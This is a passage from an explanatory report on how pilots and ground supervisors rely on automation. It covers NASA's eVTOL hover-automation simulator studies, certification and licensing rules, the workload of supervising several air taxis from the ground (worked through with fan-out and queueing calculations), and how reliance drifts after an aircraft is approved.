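Airlines rely on procedures as well as displays. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and at set points the monitoring pilot must call out information such as the height or a deviation from the approach path. Neogi and colleagues observe that crew procedures have come to require monitoring explicitly because pilots might otherwise delay or skip it under time pressure. When the monitoring pilot misses a call-out, the other pilot can notice that it is missing.

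Skitka's pairs of students had no assigned check to call out, so their results are not evidence against this measure. In the Penn State simulation of drone deliveries, however, monitoring added to each agent's work and to the information that agents had to exchange.

A pilot can say "pad clear" just by reading the adviser's mark. If the procedure requires her to name something visible only in the camera picture, such as the position of the object nearest the pad, she has to look at the picture. The call takes a couple of seconds, and in the slow case worked out earlier a two-second delay put the aircraft on the pad, so the check would have to start higher. Starting at 200 feet instead of 150 gains six seconds at the same rate of descent, though the trolley would look smaller and somebody could still walk onto the pad after the check. A pilot flying alone also has nobody to notice if she omits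 the call.

### Practice without the automation

Practice without automation is meant to preserve the skills a pilot needs to question it. The pilots in the Boeing 747 study by Casner and colleagues had more trouble with the thinking than with the hand-flying, so practicing only manual landings would miss much of the problem. To practice diversions without automation, pilots could choose an airport from the raw weather reports and then compare their choice with the system's.

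Controllers who worked with the remote-tower assistant said they would probably limit their use of it to periods of heavy traffic, partly to keep their skills.

Practising without the adviser on real flights increases the risk of landing on an obstacle. On the earlier invented figures, unaided pilots would land on an obstacle 50 times in 100,000 approaches, compared with three uncaught false CLEARs when the adviser is on. Pilots should practise in a simulator, or with a mode in which the adviser hides CLEAR but still shows BLOCKED.

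### Training with deliberate errors

Warning trainees that a system is fallible is easy, but such a warning did not stop the students in Skitka's study from overrelying on automation. Trainers can instead make the system fail without notice in the simulator, using scenes it has actually got wrong, and then show trainees what they missed.

The 1993 experiment gives this some indirect support, since people detected far more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. But those participants experienced the changes during the task, so the experiment does not show that a lesson learned in a simulator would last through months of correct marks.

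Training can reduce the number of errors pilots accept by making them more suspicious or by teaching them to recognize a missed object, but greater suspicion also leads to more needless climbs. In the hypothetical trial of 400 approaches, if training only made pilots more suspicious, their rates of accepted errors and needless climbs could both end up at about 14%. Over 10,000 approaches with one false CLEAR, they would prevent an average of 0.16 more landings on an obstacle and make about 900 more needless climbs. Training that taught them what a missed object looks like, raising their sensitivity from 2.17 to 2.67, would cut accepted errors from 30% to about 15% with no extra climbs. A training department that scores only the errors its pilots catch could not distinguish these outcomes.

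A fair test would be to train half the pilots, wait several months and then show all of them one false mark without warning. The test would need about 120 pilots in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15%. Zhang and colleagues paid each participant 150 euros for a session of about 90 minutes. At that rate, the fees for 240 pilots would be 36,000 euros. An airline could avoid most of that cost by adding the test to the simulator checks its pilots already take.

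## Air taxis with one pilot aboard

An airline can test its pilots during the simulator checks they already take, but an air taxi company starts without an experienced workforce. In *An Examination of Powered-Lift Aircraft Operations in Urban Areas* (2024), Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues noted that no pilots were yet flying eVTOL aircraft in civil operations and no authority had approved a programme to train them.

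An air taxi pilot's work will differ from an airline pilot's. In NASA's simulated approaches, pilots turned towards the landing pad from 1.2 nautical miles away. At the planned speeds they would be hovering about 75 seconds later. They then had to hover for no more than 30 seconds, because hovering drains the battery quickly, and touch down within 10 feet of a target. In poor weather, pilots may have even less time to look at the pad. American visual flight rules let helicopters fly with half a mile of visibility, which an aircraft at 70 knots covers in 22 seconds.

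An airline crew would split this work, with one pilot flying on instruments while the other watched for traffic. A single pilot has to choose between the two at any moment, although having a second pilot did not eliminate automation bias in the experiments described earlier.

### Flying through computers

Indirect flight control replaces the mechanical links between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces with electrical signals, as Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Novel eVTOL Aircraft Automation Concepts*.

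Most eVTOL designs could hardly fly without the computer that interprets those signals. A helicopter tilts its lift quickly by changing the angle of each blade as the rotor turns. An eVTOL aircraft usually manoeuvres by changing the thrust of whole rotors, which takes longer. Winged types are also unstable in hover by design, and wind pushes them about more than it does wingless types, according to *Simplified Vehicle Control Concept for a Lift Plus Cruise eVTOL Vehicle* by Kaneshige, Lombaerts and colleagues.

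NASA's simulated research aircraft weighs 6,000 pounds and has eight lifting rotors, a wing and a propeller that pushes it forward. The wing alone can hold it up only above about 80 knots. As the aircraft slows, the computers start the lifting rotors at 90 knots and treat it as hovering below 30. As it speeds up, they stop treating it as hovering at 40 knots and stop the lifting rotors at 100. The gaps between these speeds keep the computers from switching back and forth near a boundary. At 95 knots, the lifting rotors are therefore running if the aircraft is accelerating from a hover and stopped if it is slowing from cruise.

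The transition between cruise and hover changes what a control does. Raising the nose makes the aircraft climb in cruise but mainly slows it in hover. A pilot with conventional controls has to change technique partway through the approach, at low altitude.

NASA's solution uses no machine learning. Engineers wrote equations for how the aircraft should respond and how hard the computers should correct a deviation. An inspector can trace an unwanted movement back to one of those equations. Most current air taxi designs also use conventional automation for their flight controls, so EASA's AI levels do not apply to them, although a trained function such as the landing adviser could be added. Neogi and colleagues treat machine learning as a separate problem that raises questions about unintended behaviour, in addition to those about dividing work between pilot and machine.

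NASA uses a separate scale for control automation, with eight steps that run from direct control of pitch, roll and thrust, through commanding a speed or a path, to an aircraft that completes its mission without human help. An aircraft moves up a step when the pilot engages the autopilot and down when she disconnects it, whereas an AI level stays fixed. This makes NASA's scale more useful for working out what the pilot must understand at a given moment.

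### Three ways to command the aircraft

Neogi and colleagues compare three control concepts for these aircraft. The table shows what the pilot commands at the two ends of the speed range. With conventional controls, the pilot also commands pitch and bank angles at speeds in between.

| What the pilot controls | Conventional lift-plus-cruise | Unified | EZ Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Hover: rate of climb or descent. Cruise: angle of the flight path | Hover: rate of climb or descent. Cruise: how fast the flight path angle changes | Rate of climb or descent throughout |
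| Speed | Hover: forward speed. Cruise: how fast the nose rises or falls | Hover: forward speed. Cruise: acceleration, with the speed held afterwards | Change from the set speed throughout |
| Left and right | Hover: sideways speed. Cruise: how fast the aircraft rolls | Same as conventional | Rate of turn throughout |
| Nose direction | Hover: how fast the nose swings round. Cruise: sideslip, or flying partly sideways through the air | Same as conventional | Sideways speed throughout |

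The Unified concept comes from British military research on vertical-landing aircraft in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers tested the concept on a Harrier and later adapted it for the F-35B fighter. A writer for The Air Current landed on a ship's deck in an F-35B simulator while an instructor talked him through it. He described flying the aircraft as largely a matter of following procedures. NASA developed EZ Fly in the 1990s to make small aeroplanes easy for novices to fly.

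Kaneshige and colleagues built a control system on these ideas. In cruise, the pilot moves the right stick forward or back to change the flight path and sideways to roll, and twists it to control the nose. The left stick speeds the aircraft up or slows it down. The computers select the rotors, propeller or control surfaces, which reduces the pilot's control axes from five to four.

EZ Fly is the simplest to describe because its commands keep their meaning at every speed. In the Unified concept, the meaning of some commands still changes with speed, although the controls feel more consistent than conventional ones. A drawback of consistency is that a pilot who only ever commands a rate of descent has less reason to notice whether the wing or the battery-powered rotors are holding the aircraft up.

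### The hover mode

The pilot's commands change again just before landing, when the automatic hover mode engages. NASA's researchers tested three versions of the mode.

In the manual version, the pilot slows the aircraft herself. Above 10 knots, the left stick commands acceleration, so the aircraft keeps its speed if she lets go. When forward speed over the ground drops below 10 knots, hover mode engages. It holds height and direction, and stops the aircraft if she lets go of the stick. If she releases the stick at 11 knots, thinking that hover mode has engaged, the aircraft will travel about 56 feet in the next three seconds. NASA allowed an overshoot of only 20 feet beyond the landing zone.

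In the second version, the pilot presses a button and the aircraft slows by 2.5 knots every second. A circle on the map shows where it should stop. The system calculates this point relative to the moving air, so the circle drifts when the wind changes, and the pilot has to correct the aircraft's course.

In the third version, the circle stays fixed to a point on the ground and the aircraft adjusts its braking to stop there. The pilot can move the point with the sticks but otherwise only has to manage height. The system may also snap the point to a stored position near the one she chose.

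The third version can correct a late button press, which the second leaves to the pilot. From 70 knots in still air, the standard deceleration takes 28 seconds and about 1,650 feet. With the second version, a pilot who presses the button one second late will stop about 118 feet past the intended point unless she corrects the error. The third version can remove that error by braking at about 2.7 knots per second instead of 2.5, and she may never know she was late.

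The pilot therefore has something different to watch in each version. Confirming that the third version has the right point is the easiest check to skip, because the circle looks just as steady when it is locked onto the wrong place. According to Feary and colleagues, some participants looked at a status display before a run to remind themselves which version was active. A pilot in service would normally have one version, but she might fly two types of aircraft or return from flying a different one.

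### NASA's simulator studies

The first study, in February 2022, compared control concepts and stick arrangements while keeping the displays the same. Formally trained test pilots flew a decelerating approach, a precise hover and a rejected take-off. Feary and colleagues adapted these manoeuvres from an American military standard for helicopters, which sets performance limits for a task without specifying the type of aircraft. The manoeuvres exposed the difficulties near hover that led to the new automation. An earlier FAA-sponsored trial had led the team to give the simulated lifting motors more torque.

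The second study, completed in June 2024, kept the control concepts mostly the same and compared the three hover versions. All eleven pilots evaluated eVTOL aircraft for a regulator or a manufacturer, and six were test pilots. After a day of training, each pilot flew 45 approaches in the Vertical Motion Simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, a cockpit that moves inside a 120-foot tower. The researchers varied the wind, the cloud and the steepness of the approach. In some runs, another aircraft flew slowly ahead, took off or taxied onto the pad, and the pilot had to avoid it.

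*Simulator Evaluations of Assistive Hover Automation Concepts* (Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues, 2025) reports the landing results, and *Characterizing the Pilot Experience during Motion-Simulated eVTOL Approaches* (Monk, Feary and colleagues, 2025) reports the ratings. The ratings combine handling and workload on scales from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| | Manual slowing | Automatic slowing | Automatic stop at a fixed point |
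|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.40 | 4.67 | 3.46 |
| Overshoot of the landing zone, leaving out a few extreme runs | More than 20 feet in some conditions, especially tailwinds | Within 20 feet | Within 10 feet |
| Hover before touchdown, final-approach runs | More than 30 seconds in a significant share of runs | 15 to 30 seconds in about half the runs | Never more than 30 seconds |

Pilots who avoided overshooting when slowing manually usually did so by slowing early, which used more time and battery. Automation made little difference to how well pilots held the descent path, and on steep approaches in cloud with a tailwind, at least half of them braked harder than the comfort limit with every version. Lombaerts and colleagues say that 11 pilots are too few for a full statistical analysis, but the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that the automation makes ordinary landings more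 precise and less demanding.

Eye tracking showed that as the hover automation increased, pilots spent 9 to 14% more of their attention on cockpit displays during final approach, partly because the circle gave them something new to follow. Monk and colleagues link this shift to a greater risk of coming too close to other aircraft in the runs with conflicting traffic. They also mention close calls with traffic on the landing pad, which may have happened partly because pilots neglected the windows by their feet. Because the circle came with the automation, the study cannot separate the effect of the display from that of handing over the braking.

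The same cockpit would make the pad inspection in the landing-adviser example difficult. The downward camera and the map shared a screen, so a pilot who switched to the camera could no longer see the circle on the map. On NASA's normal 6-degree approach, the aircraft starts braking at about 170 feet and passes 150 feet about two seconds later. The pilot would have to inspect the pad just when she most wants to see where the aircraft will stop.

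Test pilots looked out of the window earlier than the other participants, who concentrated on the main flight display until about 250 feet from the landing zone. Testing a design with company test pilots might therefore make it look safer than it would be with the pilots who will fly it every day. Each group had only about five pilots, and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

Most participants thought the automation could be acceptable for flight tests but was not ready for live flights with operational pilots. The study's deliberately tight time limits probably lowered their opinion of the automation. A NASA timeline lists a third study for July 2025, and Monk and colleagues planned follow-up work with other aircraft types and traffic in the air.

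### When the pilot cannot help

Pilots have often saved flights after equipment failed, and Neogi and colleagues expect eVTOL aircraft to depend on people in the same way for unforeseen problems. But a pilot can help only if her commands still reach working equipment. If the system that balances an eight-rotor aircraft fails completely, it is unclear whether any stick movement could recover the aircraft, because the stick acts through that system. An assessment therefore has no clear basis for relying on the pilot's skill in that case.

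Other failures leave the pilot with some control but little time. The rotors may already be near their limits when she needs more from them. In NASA's simulated aircraft, each direction of control can use between 17 and 83% of the rotors' range, but several demands at once can still push a rotor to its maximum. A display showed the pilots the battery level and how close the rotors and sticks were to their limits, but in normal approaches they gave it only 1% of their attention. They had good reasons to look elsewhere, so they would probably notice a warning on that display too late.

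The third difficulty is the skill a pilot needs to fly with more basic controls if a fault turns off the hover mode. Horn, Lee and colleagues studied this situation in *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of Augmented Control Modes and Mode Reversions*. Their aircraft normally lets the pilot command a speed over the ground in hover, but in its basic mode she commands its attitude, so letting go of the stick no longer stops the aircraft. A pilot who last practised this a year ago has only seconds to remember a different way of flying while close to the ground.

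A new air taxi pilot may never have learned proper manual flying, and habits from other aircraft can also get in the way. Some helicopter pilots in NASA's study had trouble at first because the control sticks worked the opposite way from those they were used to. The team let participants repeat a run after such a mistake, which participants asked to do in about 1% of runs, but a pilot with passengers cannot repeat a landing.

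### Fewer errors, or rarer and worse ones

An unstable eight-rotor aircraft needs software to coordinate its motors, so designers must choose how much to simplify the pilot's controls. In NASA's study, more help from the software improved nearly every measure of landing. Software limits can also stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking too far, errors that can kill on an otherwise normal flight.

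Automation also helped in training studies. Aviation Today (2022) reported on a US Air Force study in which people with no flying experience improved quickly over two hours, especially with more automation, although their hovering skill varied widely. *Rotary-wing vs. Fixed-wing* (2024) compared 11 helicopter pilots with 28 aeroplane pilots after about two hours' training and found that automation improved hovering and take-off even for the helicopter pilots.

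However, these studies measured normal flying, where automation is strongest. Spare capacity is useful only if the pilot uses it for something important, and NASA's pilots used some of it on the displays that came with the automation. Simpler controls also allow companies to hire less experienced pilots and train them for less time. Those pilots would do well on most flights but be less prepared when the automation fails.

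The effect of simpler controls on total error depends on how often the pilot loses them and how well she copes without them. Suppose pilots with basic controls crash through poor handling once in a million landings, and simpler controls cut this to once in 10 million. The simpler controls then prevent 0.9 crashes per million landings. If half of all pilots crash when a fault takes these controls away, the benefit disappears at 1.8 such faults per million landings. If regular practice reduces the share who crash to one in ten, the benefit disappears at nine faults per million landings.

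Nobody has measured these numbers for an air taxi. The evidence favours simpler controls for landing, and the version that stops at a fixed point looks best. The evidence on traffic suggests that designers should keep the aid from drawing the pilot's eyes inside, for instance by showing the stopping point on the camera picture or in her view through the window. Neither change would help with a loss of control, where better equipment and practice in the basic mode matter more.

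### Certification and pilot licences

Regulators have often had to write special conditions for individual aircraft designs with indirect flight control. In their 2023 account of the first study, Feary and colleagues doubted that this approach could work for so many different air taxis. The FAA and EASA have since developed broader frameworks.

The FAA certifies winged eVTOL aircraft as a special class, which allows it to combine requirements from its rules for aeroplanes, helicopters and engines. It published criteria for Joby's and Archer's aircraft in 2024 and general guidance for powered-lift designs in July 2025. EASA has used a single special condition for small VTOL aircraft since 2019. It requires aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over crowded areas to be able to continue to a safe landing after a critical failure of thrust. It also limits catastrophic failures of these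 aircraft to about one per billion flight hours, the same limit as for airliners. The earlier calculations with the stricter limit therefore apply to a four-passenger European air taxi.

American and European rules are closer on pilots. Under an American rule that took effect in January 2025 and runs for ten years, a commercial pilot needs a powered-lift rating and a separate type rating for each model. The rule also provides ways to train in an aircraft with only one set of controls, where an instructor can't always take over instantly. Under EU rules that have applied since May 2025, a commercial aeroplane or helicopter pilot can qualify by gaining a type rating for the particular aircraft. Separate ratings make sense when the same stick movement can have opposite effects in two aircraft, although a rating does not show that the pilot will still remember the basic mode a year later.

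Both authorities have rules on controls and displays similar to section 1302 for large aeroplanes. Neither set of rules limits how often pilots may follow a misleading hover circle. EASA's draft AI rules would not cover the circle if it runs on conventional software.

Feary and colleagues intended their manoeuvres as a starting point for showing that an aircraft complies with such rules. A pilot could land precisely in every manoeuvre and still fail to notice an aircraft taxiing onto the pad. An authority that wants evidence about reliance would therefore need to include the traffic conflicts from the second study, including a blocked pad.

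## Air taxis supervised from the ground

Some companies plan to fly air taxis with no pilot on board. In an m:N operation, m people on the ground supervise a larger number of aircraft, N, and see only what the aircraft and other sensors send. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations, reports that American rules still require a waiver for one person to operate more than one small drone at a time. But exceptions are growing. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) reports that five American operators held certificates for m:N package delivery in limited areas by November 2024.

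The main attraction of supervising air taxis from the ground is lower cost. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary in California, considers having one supervisor for every three aircraft essential to an affordable service, according to AIN (2026).

### From watching to handing over

Suppose a supervisor is responsible for ten air taxis that fly themselves and need her only for unusual events, which the industry calls exceptions. One taxi, flight 7, starts to lose battery charge faster than planned.

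Until then she has had little to do except watch, and earlier experiments found that steady automation weakens people's monitoring. Neogi and colleagues warn that having too little to do can slow a supervisor's responses. Saephan and Sadler cite research in which people supervising several uncrewed aircraft performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time.

The supervisor then has to notice the exception. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested this with six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, who supervised simulated drones over the Dallas area for an hour at a time. About 52 minutes into each trial, the experimenters replaced the weather report with one that required the pilots to pause operations. In the first session, with about 30 drones in the air, four of the six pilots had not acted on the change more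 than two minutes later, and three still had not acted after more than five and a half minutes. The pilots knew a new report was due around that time, and their workload was normal to low. The change may have been easier to miss because the report was plain text on a slide, which the team used because they could not alter Wing's usual live weather tools.

An alarm for bad weather would help, but a storm can set off alarms for every aircraft. If each of a supervisor's ten aircraft raises four alerts, she has to sort through 40 messages to find the one about flight 7's battery. The 737 MAX crews struggled with several alerts about even a single aircraft.

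When a ground supervisor turns to one of her flights, she has to find out where it is, how much charge it has left, which pads it can reach and what traffic is nearby. A pilot on board would have been following all this since take-off. Aerospace America reports that, in work at NASA's Langley Research Center, operators told researchers they could not monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation to handle the routine parts of the flight. They could deal with only one issue at a time.

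The supervisor may also confuse one aircraft with another. Saephan and Sadler describe a NASA simulation in which 12 licensed pilots made the radio calls for four or 12 air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilots often made errors such as using the wrong callsign or speaking on the wrong frequency, whether they handled four aircraft or 12. If a supervisor sends flight 4 a diversion meant for flight 7, which has a failing battery, flight 4 is diverted unnecessarily and flight 7 stays on its route.

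The ground supervisor will often choose among landing pads that the software has ranked, with little time to redo the ranking. Her command travels over a data link, which adds a delay and may fail. If the link drops, the aircraft does what its designers programmed it to do in that case. She and the air traffic controller both need to know what that is, because neither can change it. Actions needed within seconds, such as avoiding another aircraft, cannot safely depend on her.

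Finally, she may hand flight 7 to a colleague, or hand over the other nine to concentrate on it. Urban Air Mobility News reports that operators may need to transfer flights at take-off or landing, after a mechanical failure or in crowded airspace, all of which can cause excessive workload. Neogi and colleagues recommend giving everyone on the team synchronised access to the same data. Even with identical screens, the colleague may not know that a vertiport has already refused flight 7, or each supervisor may think the other is in charge of it.

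### Ten aircraft and a storm

Robotics researchers use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a machine can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it:

N = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If each aircraft has a neglect time of 9 minutes and an interaction time of 1 minute, one supervisor can handle N = (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10 aircraft. She spends a minute on each in turn and returns to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

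The formula assumes that the aircraft need her one after another, but a storm affects all ten at once. She attends to one immediately, the next waits a minute, and the last waits nine. The last aircraft is still within its neglect time for ordinary flight, but bad weather shortens that time. If an aircraft can safely wait only three minutes in a storm, she reaches only four of the ten in time. Joby's planned flight from Dubai's airport to the Marina takes less than ten minutes, so a nine-minute wait could last almost the whole trip.

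The table shows how the number of aircraft affects her routine work and the wait in a storm. The last column assumes that each decision takes three minutes during a storm.

| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of time busy in routine flight | Wait for the last aircraft, 1 minute each | Wait for the last aircraft, 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 40% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
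| 7 | 70% | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | 9 minutes | 27 minutes |

With ten aircraft, the supervisor has no spare time even on a calm day. To be busy 40% to 70% of the time, she would need four to seven aircraft, but with seven, the last aircraft waits at least six minutes in a storm. With three, the wait is much shorter, but she is busy only 30% of the time on an ordinary day and is likely to be slow to notice changes. On these assumptions, no number of aircraft suits both ordinary and stormy days.

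Average workload is the wrong basis for approval because it does not show whether demands arrive together. Suppose each of the ten aircraft needs the supervisor's help for one minute in every 100. If their problems are unrelated, two or more aircraft need her at once in about 0.4% of minutes, and all ten almost never do. If the weather causes every problem, all ten need her at once in 1% of minutes. Both cases average one request every ten minutes, but when the weather is the cause, the last aircraft waits nine minutes for help.

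Waiting times also rise much faster than workload. Saephan and Sadler model a supervisor's radio calls as a queue, in which the average wait depends on ρ, the share of time she is busy:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average time per call

Calls took an average of 13.6 seconds in the 12-aircraft simulation. At that average, a new call would wait about 9 seconds if the supervisor is busy 40% of the time, 32 seconds at 70% and two minutes at 90%. The model assumes that calls arrive independently, which Saephan and Sadler acknowledge is restrictive. In a storm, when delays matter most, calls would cluster and the real waits would be longer.

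An aviation authority should ask how long the last aircraft would wait for attention if one event affected all of a supervisor's aircraft, and whether it could safely wait that long. Designers can shorten the queue by giving every aircraft a safe default, such as diverting to a reserved pad unless the supervisor objects. But ten aircraft diverting at once would need ten free pads, which a city with a few rooftop vertiports may not have.

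### Does the number of aircraft matter?

Adams and colleagues set out to show that the number of aircraft matters little when the automation is good. In the second session, the pilots supervised up to 96 drones at once. Their workload, estimated from wearable sensors, stayed in the normal or low range, and they clicked and searched 22% less often than in the first session. The researchers concluded that their results "debunk" the theory that supervising more aircraft harms a pilot's performance.

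That conclusion is too strong. Six pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all of them worked for Wing, which collaborated on the study. Every pilot also supervised the larger fleet second, after experiencing one sudden weather change, so practice could have hidden any harm from the extra drones.

The pilots answered more than 92% of the questions about the situation correctly in every condition. But "no change expected" was the right answer to most of the questions about what would happen next. In the weather task of the first session, when the situation did change, seven of the 12 answers to those questions were wrong.

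The finding on workload is still plausible, because Wing's pilots make very few decisions. They can pause departures or, rarely, order a drone to land, and the trial left out the landing order. One pause covers the entire fleet, so the ninety-sixth drone adds almost no work. Ten air taxis carrying passengers, with different battery levels and different pads within reach, could need ten separate decisions.

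Computer predictions are a poor substitute for such trials. The team also modelled workload for the same fleets on a scale where 60 or more means overload. The model assumed that each added drone would raise workload by less than the one before. It predicted averages of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, but the sensors never showed overload.

People who have to do more for each aircraft reach their limits much sooner. In the NASA radio simulation, pilots with 12 air taxis rated their workload near the top of the NASA-TLX scale, significantly higher than with four. *GURU* describes field trials by the American military research agency DARPA in which one person supervised 100 robots, but their workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. DroneLife (2026) reports that a NASA working group on m:N operations found that communication requirements affected workload more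 than the number of drones did. For air taxis, the two are hard to separate because each extra flight adds radio calls.

Sources repeatedly give four aircraft per person as a practical limit, but the evidence is thin. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots in one of its studies successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations. The Langley researchers believed that going from four to ten vehicles would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. A consultant who heard their presentation took this to mean that more than four would be problematic. But the operators based their concerns about ten vehicles on static mock-ups, and Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told Aerospace America that the number an operator can supervise depends on what they have to do.

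Adding supervisors to check each other helps less than it seems to. In the Penn State simulation of drone deliveries, with 60 flights and one degraded battery, researchers compared basic, full and extended monitoring, and none was perfect. How well each worked depended on which team member had the battery information and when the check took place, and more monitoring increased everyone's workload.

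### Wisk and EHang

Wisk's four-seat Generation 6 aircraft has no pilot on board. The company plans for one "Multi-Vehicle Supervisor" on the ground to oversee three of them, and in July 2026 it announced that it had simulated this with NASA. According to Wisk (2026), its supervisors spoke to air traffic controllers while the simulated aircraft followed instrument routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area. The scenarios included both normal flights and emergencies. The researchers recorded response times, delays in completing tasks, situation awareness and workload.

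These are the right things to measure, and testing emergencies is much better than testing only calm days. But Wisk's announcement gives no values for any of these measures. Outsiders can't check its claim that the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of the 1:3 ratio without knowing how long the third aircraft waited when all three needed help. The announcement also doesn't mention wrong advice from the automation, so the exercise is not evidence about overreliance.

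Wisk also argues that its arrangement removes the single point of failure of having one pilot, according to BriefGlance's *Wisk Doubles Down on Autonomous Flight, Accelerates Air Taxi Race*. It does remove the risk that a pilot collapses with passengers on board and nobody to take over. But a distracted supervisor is unavailable to three aircraft at once, so the argument holds only if each aircraft can finish its flight safely without the supervisor's help.

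The FAA has not approved this kind of passenger service. Daleo notes in *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* that FAA rules currently restrict flying several uncrewed aircraft, and that Wisk plans to validate its supervision model with real flights. *Second Gen 6 Aircraft Accelerates Wisk's Flight Test Program* (50SKYSHADES, 2026) reports that Wisk has a place in the federal air taxi pilot programme through the Texas Department of Transportation. Taking part lets Wisk gather experience but does not certify the aircraft or the ratio of supervisors to aircraft.

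EHang is much further along in China, where the aviation authority certified its pilotless EH216-S in 2023 but has yet to give final approval for public ticket sales. Staff in a ground control centre monitor the aircraft along preset routes, and passengers do not control it. Preset routes leave a supervisor less to work out in an emergency, because the company can choose alternative landing sites in advance.

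EHang's 17 months of trial operations could be the best source of evidence on ground supervision of passenger aircraft. The length of the trials is public, but that alone doesn't show how many aircraft each person watched, how often staff had to step in or how quickly they did so. Without those figures, regulators elsewhere cannot tell whether the supervisors kept the flights safe or had almost nothing to do.

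### Coordinating with other traffic

Supervisors must also talk to air traffic control. The FAA expects the first urban air taxi operations to use ordinary voice radio, according to Saephan and Sadler. A northbound flight in their simulation needed seven calls, so 12 such flights would need 84, or about 19 minutes of radio time. Sending clearances as text did not significantly reduce workload. Voice was faster but produced the most errors. In 26 of 1,117 voice exchanges, the supervising pilot did not read the clearance back, so the controller had no chance to catch a misunderstanding.

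A controller may also wrongly assume that someone is free to answer for each aircraft. If one supervisor speaks for three aircraft and is busy with one, calls to the other two go unanswered. Wisk has proposed "Automated Flight Rules", under which digital messages would eventually replace much of this talk. That would save time, but it would also remove one of the few routine tasks that keep a supervisor aware of each flight.

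With no pilot on board to look out of the window, an air taxi depends on sensors to detect other aircraft. In an August 2025 test, Wisk flew a helicopter to fine-tune a ground-based radar that could help remotely piloted aircraft avoid traffic (NASA, 2025). If the supervisor's display and the air taxi's avoidance software both rely on that radar, an aircraft that the radar misses will be missing from both.

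HAIKU, the European project behind the remote-tower assistant, also has a use case on urban air mobility. Its AI assistant supports a citywide coordinator of drones and air taxis rather than the supervisor of one company's fleet. If the coordinator had to clear a corridor for a rescue helicopter and the assistant proposed new routes for 20 aircraft, she could accept them all with one action, but checking each route for ten seconds would take more than three minutes. A wrong proposal could also send aircraft from several companies towards each other before any of their supervisors noticed.

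The HAIKU reviews described earlier did not cover the city coordinator, whose decisions affect more aircraft at once. Trials for this role should include proposals that are wrong for only one or two of 20 aircraft, because those are the hardest to spot.

In *Safe automation and human factors in aviation*, a call for research on AI assistants, the European Commission asks for control to pass safely back to people when automation cannot cope. This is a reasonable goal for a cockpit, but when a coordinator is responsible for 20 aircraft, or a supervisor for ten in a storm, returning control of them all at once might be the most dangerous thing the automation could do.

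### When nobody can intervene

If nobody can intervene, as at EASA's Level 3B, nobody in the operation can overrely in the sense used here, because no user receives an output to follow or check. The system can still make errors. In the earlier example, the landing adviser gave 10 false CLEAR marks in every 100,000 approaches, and pilots missed 3 of them. If the same adviser controlled the landing with no pilot, all 10 would go uncaught, so landings on obstacles would more than triple even though overreliance had fallen to zero.

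Engineers and the authority still decide to rely on the adviser. The engineers do so when they judge that their test images cover enough evenings with low sun, and the authority does so when it accepts their evidence. They are better placed to find the flaw than a pilot with 18 seconds, because they have months to check and can demand more data or an independent sensor. But their mistakes affect every aircraft of that type. They can also trust a good record too much, as Boeing did with the assumptions about pilots that it used for all its models.

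A supervisor who can intervene only sometimes is in the most awkward position. Amy Pritchett, who led the Penn State research, told a conference in 2026 that under FAA rules a pilot in command, even a remote one, can delegate authority to automation but not responsibility for the outcome. She criticised designs that expect people to wait for rare failures and then take over instantly, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She wants automation that can detect its limits and request help. The supervisor would then have less to monitor, though in a storm ten aircraft could request help at once.

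She also pointed out that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal airline flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. If air taxis had even a quarter of that rate, a supervisor responsible for 60 flights a day would face three malfunctions daily. Designers would have to decide in advance which malfunctions the aircraft can handle alone.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which is about AI systems in general, describes people who supervise without real authority or resources as "liability sponges", blamed for failures that others shaped. The supervisor in the storm could become one if the tenth aircraft comes to harm after waiting nine minutes, because she would be legally responsible for it but would have had no chance to help. The company that gave her ten aircraft and the authority that approved the ratio would have made that outcome possible, and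 they could have calculated the wait beforehand.

An applicant could still write "supervisor intervenes" in the hazard assessment for each of the ten flights, and each entry would look reasonable by itself. For a failure that can affect the whole fleet, analysts should credit her intervention only for as many aircraft as she can reach in time, and assess the others as if nobody were supervising them.

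## Monitoring reliance after approval

An authority approves an air taxi based partly on evidence from pilots who have used its landing adviser for a few hours or days. A year later, the same pilots may use the adviser quite differently, even if its software has not changed.

Part of the change comes from ordinary learning. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint working group of the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, cites a 2011 Boeing survey about the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. Of the pilots surveyed, 62% said they needed three to 12 months of airline flying to feel comfortable with it. Pilots who are comfortable with the system know its quirks, which helps them catch some errors, but they may also feel less need to check it.

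Adherence to procedures also drifts, and the working group found that pilots sometimes skip standard procedures because nothing bad seems to follow. Unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits near the ground, show how this can happen. Airlines generally tell crews to break off such an approach, but on flights with trained observers aboard, 97% of unstabilised approaches ended in a safe landing, and most of those landings were entirely normal. Crews broke off the other 3%, and 98% of the climbs that followed exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. A pilot who learned only from these results would conclude that continuing is the smoother option, and she could conclude the same about skipping the pad inspection.

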